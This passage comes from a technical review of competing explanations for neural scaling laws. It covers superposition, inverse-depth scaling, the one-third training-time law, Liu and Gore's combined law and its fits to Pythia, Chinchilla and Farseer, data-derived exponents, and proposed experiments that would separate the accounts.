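Weakly correlated updates may seem to conflict with the idea that layers do the same job. But a small shared part is enough, because shared parts add up while the rest partly cancels. If every update has length s/ℓ, and c is the cosine of the angle between any two of them, the squared length of their sum is

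s² [c + (1 − c)/ℓ]

With 24 layers and c = 0.1, any two updates are 84 degrees apart, yet the shared part accounts for 73% of the squared length of their sum.

The loss of real models supports the same conclusion less precisely. The fit to Chinchilla runs that gave a width exponent of 0.98 also gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Liu and colleagues fitted 203 runs after dropping the 40 with the highest loss. When they excluded the first and last layers from the depth, the exponent became 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are far from 3. They also refitted the formula to random resamples of the runs and obtained 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That spread is hard to reconcile with a standard error of 0.3, and the wider range is safer because width and depth grow together in the Chinchilla models.

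Averaging need not extend over the whole network. Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model has to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the name of the tower and restored one hidden state at a time. Two separate groups of layers in Pythia-12b helped recover the answer. A network could therefore have a fixed number of stages, each a group of layers that averages within itself, and adding layers would make each group larger.

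### A possible source of similar layers

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests why many layers would attempt the same task. The models in the paper receive a list of labeled inputs and a new input without a label. The correct answer is the average label of the two listed inputs most similar to the new one. Ordinary attention converts similarity scores into weights with softmax, so a layer can put nearly all its weight on a few inputs. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights and cannot fully exclude the less similar inputs.

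With linear attention, the loss stopped falling after one or two layers. With softmax attention it kept falling towards a floor, and the part above the floor was roughly proportional to 1/ℓ for every data spectrum that Peng and colleagues tried. The output of their softmax model is an average of ℓ predictions, one per layer. Let A be the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. The loss is then exactly

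L = C + (A − C)/ℓ

Errors that the layers share set the floor C, while the differences between layers average out. The formula holds for any set of predictions, so it gives an inverse law only if A and C approach constants as depth grows, as they did in these experiments.

The result makes the mechanism plausible, but the experimental design partly builds it in. In the main experiments every layer read the same unchanged context, which made the network an ensemble. The linear models also followed a different rule about which tokens could pass on information, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the nonlinearity. Peng and colleagues report similar signs of inverse-depth scaling after relaxing some of these simplifications. The result also depends on the task. When the model only had to copy the label of a matching input, one softmax layer solved the problem and further layers did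 not help.

### Training time with and without a bottleneck

Superposition may also affect how fast a model learns its weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied a model related to the toy model, with 1,024 sparse features whose frequencies fall as 1/i^α (they write a for the data exponent α). The network has to output the i-th feature multiplied by i^(−b), so a larger b makes the outputs for rare features smaller. Chen and colleagues call this the decay of channel importance.

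Without superposition, each feature has its own weight, which approaches its target exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. In suitable units of time, the loss is

L(t) ∝ Σ_i i^(−(α+2b)) e^(−2t/i^α)

By time t the network has learned the features up to a rank of about t^(1/α). The remaining loss is the sum over the rest, which the same integral as before turns into a power law:

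L(t) ∝ t^(−(α+2b−1)/α)

When b is 0, the exponent is (α − 1)/α, the value that the quantization theory gives for training steps. For α = 1.1, this is about 0.09.

With superposition, the network compresses the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions along fixed random directions. Training adjusts a matrix in this smaller space, and the network then uses the same directions, a bias and a ReLU to produce the output. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t whatever α and b were. Ten times as much training reduces the loss by 90% with an exponent of 1, compared with 19% with an exponent of 0.09.

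The speed-up seems to occur because random directions mix frequent and rare features. An update that helps a frequent feature also changes the weights that rare features use, and the losses on all features fell together instead of in order of frequency. But the narrow network's advantage is temporary, because the bottleneck eventually makes its loss level off, while the full-width network's loss can keep falling towards zero.

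The tenfold difference between the exponents also overstates the gap at this network size, because 0.09 applies to infinitely many features. With only 1,024 features, the sum above has a local slope of about 0.27 when the network has learned the first ten and 0.49 when it has learned the first hundred. The two networks also differ in more than superposition, since the full-width one has no ReLU or bias. Chen and colleagues do not settle where the 1/t law comes from. Their analysis of a linear version explains why the network learns features at similar rates, but an exponent of 1 appears only with the ReLU and the bias. That exponent is also not unique to superposition, because according to the same theory, the loss falls roughly as 1/t without any bottleneck if frequencies fall exponentially instead of as a power law.

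### One third from softmax

*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) obtained a much smaller exponent from a model of the language-model head. In this model, a single matrix, the student, converts random hidden states into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The student is trained to match the probabilities from a fixed matrix of the same kind, the teacher. The student's scores have standard deviation β, and the teacher's have standard deviation β*. The teacher's probabilities are sharply peaked only if β* is large. When the student's weights start at zero, they soon point in the right directions and then mainly grow, so most of training consists of raising β.

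Suppose β is already large but still far below β*. The teacher is then almost certain of one token for nearly every input. The student's loss comes mainly from near-ties, where its two highest scores differ by about 1 or less. Gaps between scores are proportional to β, so near-ties make up a share of inputs proportional to 1/β, and

L ≈ c/β

for some constant c. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss:

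dβ/dτ ∝ −dL/dβ ∝ 1/β²

It follows that β³ is proportional to τ, so β grows as τ^(1/3), and

L ∝ 1/τ^(1/3)

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. It falls slowly because softmax needs larger and larger scores to produce a probability near 1, while the gradient that increases those scores keeps shrinking.

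To test the prediction on language models, Liu and colleagues evaluated saved checkpoints of several Pythia models and fitted the loss as a constant plus a power of τ. The exponents were close to 1/3, and subtracting each model's constant made the curves for different sizes coincide. OLMo models gave similar exponents.

The agreement is better than the theory alone gives reason to expect. The derivation holds only when β is well above a threshold of about 4.55 (for normally distributed scores) and well below β*. Liu and colleagues estimate from the entropy of text that β* is at least 6.87. If it is close to that minimum, the upper limit on β is only about 1.5 times the lower one, whereas the toy model showed its clearest power law at a β* of about 100. In Pythia, the standard deviation of the scores also grew roughly as τ^(1/3) at first and then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling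 at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later decline to changes in the direction of the weights. They saw the same behavior in toy models with weight decay, but have no derivation for it.

### Why the two time laws differ

The main difference is the loss function. Under squared error, the target is a finite number and the gradient on a weight is proportional to its remaining error. Each feature in the network without superposition therefore approaches its target exponentially, and the power law comes from the spread of rates across features, which a bottleneck changes. Under softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as 1/β² long before the scores are large enough, so even learning along a single direction follows a power law.

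The models also differ in which parts are trained. Chen and colleagues fix the input and output directions and train what lies between them, while only the head is trained in the one-third model. Overlap alone does not produce the 1/t law, because the one-third model's output rows also overlap, with 128 rows in 32 dimensions.

Both effects could occur in the same language model. If one part of its loss fell as 1/t and another as 1/t^(1/3), the part that fell more slowly would dominate late in training, which fits the exponents that Liu and colleagues measured in Pythia.

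### The combined law

Liu and Gore combine the three laws by adding them:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

The terms stand for the errors due to incomplete training, limited width, limited depth and the unpredictability of text. Each term is the leading part of the error from its source. Liu and Gore assume that interactions between the sources become negligible in large, well-trained models.

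The best shape for a given number of parameters follows from the middle two terms. Substituting ℓ = N/(12m²) gives

c_m/m + 12 c_ℓ m²/N

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m³ = c_m N/(24 c_ℓ). Replacing N with 12m²ℓ again, we get

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

The best ratio of width to depth, or aspect ratio, is therefore the same at every size. At this ratio the width term is twice the depth term, and their sum is

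c_N/N^(1/3), with c_N = 3^(4/3) c_m^(2/3) c_ℓ^(1/3)

Doubling both width and depth multiplies the parameters by eight and halves this part of the loss.

The exponent of 1/3 is close to Chinchilla's 0.348, although Chinchilla's models do not have a constant shape. Their depth grew roughly as m^0.67. The match survives because small departures from the best shape hardly affect the loss. If ℓ grows as m^q, the width term falls as N^(−1/(2+q)) and the depth term as N^(−q/(2+q)). Near the best shape, where the width term counts twice as much, the average exponent is

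[2/(2+q) + q/(2+q)]/3 = 1/3

for any q. A parameter exponent near 1/3 is therefore poor evidence for a constant shape.

To include compute, Liu and Gore replace τ with the number of training tokens D. This is reasonable when a model reads its data once, with similar batch sizes and learning rates across runs. The reducible loss is then c_D/D^(1/3) + c_N/N^(1/3). For fixed compute C = 6ND, the product of the two terms is fixed, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives D/N = (c_D/c_N)³ and

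L − L₀ = 2 (c_N c_D)^(1/2) (6/C)^(1/6)

The best model size and amount of data both grow with compute C as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as 1/C^(1/6). Ten times the compute reduces this loss by about 32%, and halving it takes 64 times the compute. At this optimum, training, width and depth contribute to the reducible loss in the ratio 3:2:1.

Liu and Gore also infer that the number of steps, rather than the supply of new text, may limit training, so reusing data could continue to lower the loss. Their fits do not test this, because steps and new tokens increase together when each text is used only once.

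### Fits to three model families

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients and the floor. They then let the exponents vary as a check.

| | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 8 models, 13 checkpoints each | 245 runs | 404 runs |
| Left out | First one or two checkpoints; the two smallest models from the width and depth fit | 10 runs with the fewest tokens | 80 runs with the highest loss |
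| Exponents fixed in advance | Time 1/3, width 1, depth 1 | Data 1/3, width 1, depth 1 | Data 1/3, parameters 1/3 |
| Exponents when free | Time 0.31 to 0.37 in four models | Data 0.34 ± 0.01, width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20 | Data 0.349 ± 0.009, parameters 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Best aspect ratio m/ℓ | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | Cannot be determined |
| Best tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

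Pythia gives good evidence on training time but little on width and depth, because the width and depth fit estimates three coefficients from only six models. Farseer cannot separate the effects of width and depth, because its models were designed to keep the two exactly proportional. The test of the separate width and depth laws therefore depends mainly on Chinchilla.

The free exponents are close to the predicted ones, but several differ from them by two or three standard errors, and they depend on which runs are included. For Chinchilla, dropping the 40 runs with the highest loss gave a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, while dropping the 10 with the fewest tokens gave 0.34 ± 0.01, a difference several times either stated error. For both Chinchilla and Farseer, Liu and Gore chose how many runs to drop by minimising the average standard error of the fitted coefficients, with the exponents already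 fixed. This rule can favour runs that fit the assumed formula. The exponents also depend on the form of the equation, as the two Farseer fits by Videau and colleagues showed.

With runs grouped by similar compute C, the best model size grew as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer, close to the predicted exponent of 1/2. Liu and Gore located each optimum with a curve that already assumed exponents of 1/3, so this check is not fully independent of the theory.

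A model's shape, meaning its ratio of width to depth, is a harder test of the formula. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the best ratio is 64, and Liu and Gore report that any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5% of the reducible loss. The formula gives closer to 7% at both ends of that range, which is still small. Liu and Gore suggest that this flat optimum explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered.

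Kaplan's 6-layer model, with an aspect ratio of about 715, was far outside this range, yet its loss was within 3% of the 48-layer model's. The Chinchilla coefficients give a combined width and depth loss of 0.59 for the shallow model and 0.30 for the deep one. Kaplan's formula gives a total loss of roughly 2.3 for models of this size, so the difference of 0.29 is about 12% of the total, or four times the difference Kaplan reported. The coefficients come from different text and a different tokenizer, and a law for large depths may not apply to six layers. But the mismatch is even larger with Pythia's coefficients. At small depths, the inverse law seems to overestimate how much having fewer layers increases the loss.

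### Small models that prefer to grow deeper

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, compared shapes directly. They trained Transformers that predict text one byte at a time, in 152 configurations at twelve parameter budgets from 0.3 million to 50 million. Within each budget they traded depth against width. They then fitted the validation loss with a curve whose preferred depth could change with the budget, and found

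ℓ ∝ N^0.46 and m ∝ N^0.27

If the aspect ratio were constant, width and depth would both grow as N^0.33. Instead, the fitted aspect ratio falls by a factor of about 2.6 between the smallest and largest budgets.

If the loss still separates into a width term and a depth term, the preferred shape depends on the ratio of their exponents:

ℓ ∝ N^(1/(1 + 2α_ℓ/α_m))

where α_ℓ is the depth exponent. A value of 0.46 requires α_ℓ to be about 0.59 times α_m. With a width exponent of 1, the loss from limited depth would fall only as 1/ℓ^0.59. The free fit to Chinchilla gives a ratio of about 1.1 instead, and a preferred depth that grows as N^0.31.

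The best configurations are closer to a constant aspect ratio than the fitted curve is. The best depth was 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters and 40 at 50 million, and these two values alone imply an exponent of 0.37. The fitted curve gives depths of about 3 and 32 at the same budgets. If every layer had the standard 12m² weights, the best widths would have been about 65 and 320, for aspect ratios of roughly 11 and 8. By this estimate, the larger disagreement with Liu and Gore is over the size of the ratio, for which their best values are 37 and 64.

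Model size is one possible reason for both differences. Liu and Gore expect their law to hold only for large models, and they excluded Pythia's 70 and 160 million parameter models from the width and depth fit as too small. All of Sun's models are smaller still, and interactions between width and depth may matter at that size. However, one known correction would make total depth in shallow networks grow more slowly than N^(1/3), when explaining the difference requires faster growth. The correction assumes that the first and last layers have fixed functions, in which case ℓ − 2 should grow in proportion to width.

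The training recipe could also shift the result. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head only four dimensions, far fewer than usual, so the number of heads rose with width. They adjusted the feed-forward blocks to match each budget, so the layers' proportions varied between model shapes. Larger models also trained on more data, and both computation and tuning differed across depths. Sun and colleagues therefore claim their exponents only for the range and recipe they studied.

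Predicting bytes may itself favour depth. A byte-level model has to assemble letters into words, which a tokenizer does in advance for an ordinary language model, and this may take several layers. It also has only 256 output symbols, so a narrow head limits it less. In the combined law, these effects would raise c_ℓ and lower c_m, making the best shape deeper and narrower without changing any exponent. They could explain the low aspect ratio, but not a steady drift in that ratio as models grow.

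Sun and colleagues also looked for a link between good shapes and overlap. Their measure captures how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs and how much the responses to different inputs overlap. Across shapes, it correlated with the loss at 0.95 or higher at each budget of 10 million parameters or more, but the correlation was slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million. The measure covers the whole network at once, so the finding does not separate loss due to limited width from loss due to limited depth.

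The evidence for a drifting shape is weaker than the fitted exponent suggests. Sun and colleagues tested their formulas on budgets left out of the fit. The curve with a moving preferred depth had a typical error of 0.070, compared with 0.084 for a formula based on budget alone. A formula with separate depth and width effects did almost as well, at 0.072, and was better for choosing shapes. The shapes chosen with it had an average loss 0.0016 above the best available, compared with 0.0060 for those chosen with the moving-depth curve.

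## Where the theories predict different things

We cannot tell from a good fit to the combined law which mechanism produces its width term. For that, we need cases where the mechanisms predict different results.

| | Overlap | Omission | Coarse resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Dimensions in which to keep features apart | Room for features (counted in dimensions) or for quanta (counted in parameters) | Parameters with which to divide up a surface |
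| What the data must look like | Sparse features, far more numerous than dimensions | Frequencies that fall as 1/rank^α, with α above 1 | A smooth function on a surface of dimension d |
| Predicted exponent | 1, for width | α − 1, for width (features) or parameters (quanta) | At least 4/d, for parameters |
| Effect of changing the data | Changes the coefficient, and the exponent only if α is above about 1.5 | Changes the exponent through α | Changes the exponent through d |
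| When scaling stops | When width reaches the number of features | When every feature or quantum has room | When the cells are smaller than the finest detail of the function |

The theories disagree mainly about how changing the data affects scaling laws. Liu and Gore argue that data affect the coefficients but not the exponents, while the omission and resolution accounts derive the exponent from the data. If a model's shape stays constant as it grows, Liu and Gore's width and depth laws together give a parameter exponent of 1/3 on any data.

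### Text, images and video

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers to predict several kinds of data one token at a time. Their image, video and mathematics models were nearly identical apart from input length, with a width about ten times the depth. The loss curve fitted to each included a floor.

| Data | Parameter exponent |
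|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 |
| Video | 0.24 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 |

An exponent of 1/3 would mean that ten times the parameters cut the reducible loss by 54%. The fits give 42% for the smallest images and 26% for the largest. (For language, Henighan and colleagues give 0.070, but that fit has no floor and so is not comparable.)

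The three sets of images are the most informative comparison because they contain the same pictures at different resolutions. The change in the exponent fits the coarse-resolution account. Sharper pictures have more independent detail, and the implied dimension, 4/α_N, rises with resolution from 17 to 31.

Uncertainty about the floor could explain part of that change. According to the fitted formulas, a model with a billion parameters has a loss per token only 0.02 above the floor at 8 × 8 pixels, but 0.12 above it at 32 × 32. The true floor for the larger images could therefore be further above the fitted one, which would raise their exponent. This explanation works less well for the smallest images, because their floor is much better determined and their exponent is still well below 1/3.

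The training method may also affect the measured exponents. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of compute in every domain. Hoffmann and colleagues later found a power of about 0.5 for language, so the older training method may have distorted the exponents for other data too.

Like byte-level text models, the pixel-based models have only 256 possible tokens (here, colour values), so their output rows need not overlap once the width reaches 256. Models with the layer sizes that Henighan and colleagues describe reach this width at about five million parameters. The loss kept following a power law in much larger models. Overlap between output rows therefore cannot be the only source of a power law in model size, although features inside the layers could still overlap.

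*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) describes a newer image model that generates a picture from coarse to fine. Its parameter exponent is 0.23 for the loss on the last scale and 0.20 for the loss averaged over all scales. These fits don't include a loss floor, so the exponents for the reducible loss are probably higher and could be close to 1/3.

### An exponent calculated from text

The strongest theoretical case that data determine a scaling exponent is for the exponent for dataset size. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that more data let a model use words further back in the text.

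Two measurable regularities turn this idea into a prediction. First, the correlation between tokens k positions apart falls roughly as 1/k^c. With D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is of order 1/√D, so a model can detect a correlation only if it is larger than that. The longest usable distance, or horizon, is therefore

k* ∝ D^(1/(2c))

Second, the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Its remaining uncertainty approaches a floor as 1/k^g. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, the horizon alone limits the loss, and

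L − L∞ ∝ D^(−g/(2c))

On TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured c = 0.88 and g = 0.325, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. Ten times as much data extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and reduces the loss by 35%. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025.

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on increasing amounts of each text, with neither model size nor compute limiting the loss. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions over most of the range. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths have the same shape after rescaling, and this largely held for the measured curves. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than D^(−g/(2c)), as the assumption of quick learning within the horizon requires.

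The agreement is impressive because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust the exponent to fit the learning curves. However, they estimated g from the losses of trained models, since nobody can count the frequencies of all long contexts. The horizon in their largest experiments was only a few tens of tokens. Extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 2,048 would take about 1,700 times as much data according to the TinyStories formula, so the theory is untested at the context lengths of current models.

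It is also less clear that the two texts have different exponents. The predictions differ by 0.044, about 1.6 times their combined standard error. Under the theory, exponents should vary between texts, but this pair is weak evidence that they do.

These exponents are hard to compare with Liu and Gore's 1/3 because the two sides treat the floor differently. The formula describes the loss above the floor, but Cagnetta and colleagues fit g as a plain power law and rescale the losses in a way that is valid only if the floor is negligible. As with Kaplan's fit, leaving the floor out of the fit lowers the measured slope. If half of the loss is reducible, a true exponent of 1/3 gives a slope of 0.17, in the middle of the range that Cagnetta and colleagues predict. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from what each side measures.

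Cagnetta and colleagues also propose that different architectures share an exponent and differ only in their coefficients. They agree with Liu and Gore that many models belong to one class, but disagree about whether the exponent of that class changes with the data. Their theory makes no prediction about width.

### Power laws from random graphs

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data does not. They built a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, then generated sequences by stepping from each node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each node had about 13 neighbours, and none was much more common than the others. Neither node frequencies nor step frequencies followed a power law.

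The loss of two-layer Transformers trained to predict the next node still followed a power law. With the amount of data fixed, the parameter exponent averaged 1.03, and the power-law fit's mean squared error was about one-seventh that of the best exponential fit.

This result is evidence against omission as a general explanation. If a network of width m stored only m of the nodes, it would leave out a share of 1 − m/8,192. That share falls only from 98% to 50% as the width grows from 128 to 4,096, and the decline doesn't follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues add that sequences of arbitrary symbols have no obvious data surface. They leave open the possibility that power laws develop in a model's internal activations during training, in which case a version of the older theories could survive.

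However, the same experiments show that the exponent changes with the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models on a series of increasingly realistic texts. The simplest came from a bigram model, which samples each token based only on the one before it. Small Transformers trained on web text generated the intermediate ones.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data-size exponent | Approximate width exponent |
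|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Text from a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| Text from a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.6 |

The width exponents are rough conversions that assume widths from 128 to 4,096 in every row. The conversion matters because these parameter counts include the embedding table. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and only two layers, the table holds most of the parameters up to a width of about 2,100, so the parameter count is nearly proportional to width over much of the range. An exponent of 0.98 for parameters therefore corresponds to a smaller width exponent here than the value of about 2 it would give in a deep model.

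This design holds depth constant, so it isolates width better than comparisons between published model families do. The results do not support a universal width exponent of 1. For web text, the exponent is well below 1. For the larger graph it is high, partly because the widest models have half as many dimensions as there are nodes, which makes the smallest possible squared overlap fall faster than 1/m. This explains only part of the high value, because the average exponent of that overlap over this range is only about 1.2.

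A defender of the overlap account could reply that predicting a whole distribution over next tokens differs from recovering a few active features, so the toy model's exponent need not carry over. A weaker reply is that these models are too small. Guo and colleagues found that width has a weak, data-dependent effect on the loss until a network is wide enough to store every feature. This may apply to web text, where many features could be active at once, but it explains the bigram data poorly because only the current token matters there. With one active feature out of 50,257, the formula for the critical width gives about 11, far below the width of the narrowest model.

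Barkeshli and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about their exponents. The values changed with the range of sizes included in a fit, and the results on random graphs depended on a careful search for good training settings. On web text, the parameter exponent was 0.50 with maximal update parameterization, which sets initial weights and learning rates according to width, and 0.35 with the standard method. Context length and batch size also differed, so the method may not be the whole cause. If it is, a change in training can change the exponent even when the data stay the same.

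Barkeshli and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. When the amount of data is fixed and each token is used once, every model takes the same number of training steps. Larger models may then do better because they learn faster, even when a smaller one could represent the answer. The researchers suggest that perfect optimisation at every size might remove the power law in model size. That would be a problem for all three accounts in the opening table, since each attributes the loss to what a small model cannot hold or compute.

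### Early and late training

Liu and Gore propose that each side is right about a different stage of training. Early in training, a model's next-token probabilities are fairly flat, and softmax behaves almost like a linear function. The exponents at this stage depend on the data, as in the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. Later, the probabilities become sharply peaked, and the one-third law applies regardless of the data.

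The comparison with Cagnetta and colleagues is inexact because their exponent relates the final losses of models trained on different amounts of text, not the losses at different points in one long run. Liu and Gore connect the two by treating training time and dataset size as proportional, but a model trained with plenty of compute on a small dataset could already have peaked outputs.

The order of the stages also needs an explanation. If the reducible loss is the sum of one term that falls as 1/D^0.16 and another that falls as 1/D^(1/3), the first term dominates late in training rather than early, because it falls more slowly. Liu and Gore's account therefore requires the first, data-dependent term to end or change its rate of decline. It would end if the horizon reached the maximum context length, because the remaining uncertainty would then be constant and a fit would include it in the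 floor. The change would then depend on the context length, whereas Liu and Gore attribute it to peaked outputs.

The data-size exponents reported by Barkeshli and colleagues offer some support for the proposal. From the bigram model to web text, the estimated entropy of the next token falls from 5.4 to 3.2, so the target probabilities become more peaked. The exponent also falls, from 0.55 to 0.41, closer to 1/3. But entropy alone cannot explain the exponents, because on the larger random graph, with about 13 equally likely next nodes, the entropy is only about 2.5 and the exponent is 0.75.

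A direct test would use two texts for which the formula g/(2c) gives clearly different exponents. The same architecture would be trained on each text until its outputs were sharply peaked, with a context long enough that the horizon did not reach its limit. Liu and Gore's proposal predicts that both curves approach an exponent of 1/3 once the floor is subtracted, and that each curve bends when the model's outputs sharpen. The proposal would be wrong if the exponents stayed different long after that point, or if models with peaked outputs still followed the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues.

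Even a successful test would settle only the exponent for training time and leave open whether data determine the width exponent. Chen and colleagues found that a width bottleneck removed the data dependence of the time exponent in their toy network, but they did not derive a width law.

### Does encouraging superposition help?

Changing how a model stores its features and measuring the effect on the loss is more direct than comparing datasets, which changes many things at once. Liu and colleagues did this in the toy model with weight decay. They suggest that encouraging superposition in language models could let smaller models match larger ones, and cite nGPT, the design with fixed vector lengths.

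nGPT's better performance and faster training are weak evidence for this idea. In the toy model, negative weight decay helps by giving a direction to features that would otherwise have none. The ordinary language models that Liu and colleagues measured already had no near-zero rows in their heads, so fixing the row lengths could not have added missing tokens. It might help with other features inside the layers, but to show this, one would have to measure those features in both designs.

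Fixed lengths could also speed up training for a different reason. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. If a model used these products directly as scores, softmax could give the right token a probability of at most about 0.00015 in a vocabulary of 50,000. A model with fixed lengths therefore needs a separate factor to enlarge its scores. Under the one-third law, late training is slow because these scores grow slowly. A design that sets their scale separately could learn faster even if its features overlapped as before.

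Lower loss at one model size could come from a better exponent or a better coefficient. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer optimiser that seems to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. To test the claim about superposition, one would train standard and fixed-length models at several widths, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and compare their exponents and overlaps. Liu and colleagues' account predicts that the fixed-length models will store more features and have a lower coefficient. If these models had lower loss but stored the same number of features with the same overlaps, superposition would not explain the improvement.

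Liu and colleagues expect weight decay to suppress superposition. Decay also affects the stability of training and the size of the scores, so a change in loss alone would not identify the cause. An experiment would have to show that decay changed the overlaps and that the loss changed by the amount predicted from the overlaps.

### A test that separates the accounts

The cleanest experiment would change two things independently: the frequencies of the features, and the part of the network that receives extra parameters.

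The data would be artificial sequences built from a known list of, say, 100,000 features. The feature frequencies would follow a power law, with α = 1.1 in one version and 1.4 in the other. The rules that link features to the next token would be the same in both. The experimenter chooses the probabilities, so they know the entropy of the next token exactly and don't have to estimate the loss floor by extrapolating a curve. Both values of α are low enough that strongly superposed toy networks have a width exponent near 1.

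At a fixed depth, one set of models would have wider hidden states. A second set would keep the hidden-state width fixed and have larger feed-forward blocks, which add parameters but no dimensions for storing features between layers. For a very long list of features, the accounts predict the following.

| Account | Wider hidden state, α = 1.1 and 1.4 | Larger feed-forward blocks only |
|---|---|---|
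| Overlap | Width exponent near 1 in both versions | Loss levels off at a value set by the width |
| Omitted features | Width exponent 0.1, then 0.4 | Loss levels off at a value set by the width |
| Unlearned quanta | Width exponent 0.2, then 0.8 | Loss keeps falling, with parameter exponents of 0.1 and 0.4 |
| Coarse resolution | The same width exponent in both versions, set by the dimension d | Loss keeps falling, with a parameter exponent of about 4/d |

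An experimenter can tell overlap from omission by changing the feature frequencies, and from coarse resolution by changing how the model's parameters are allocated. The second test is needed because a surface with d = 8 would also give a width exponent of 1 at fixed depth.

The finite list makes the omission exponents larger than in the table. Between widths of 128 and 4,096, the exact sums over omitted features give exponents of about 0.27 and 0.47, which are still easy to tell from 1. Every width would have to be above the critical width, and training would have to continue until the loss stopped falling. Otherwise, slow learning could look like a lack of room. Repeating the experiment at a second depth would show how much of the remaining loss comes from having too few layers.

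A width exponent near 1 in both versions would not by itself establish interference as the cause. The squared overlaps between the known features would also have to fall as 1/m and account for both the size and the slope of the loss. If the loss kept falling when only the feed-forward blocks grew, the resource model of Song and colleagues would be another possible explanation.

Artificial data can show which mechanism operates under known conditions, but not whether language meets those conditions. Researchers can repeat the feed-forward comparison on ordinary text because it does not require a list of features. If a language model with a fixed hidden-state width and depth kept improving at the usual rate as its feed-forward blocks grew, hidden-state width could not be the main limit on its loss.
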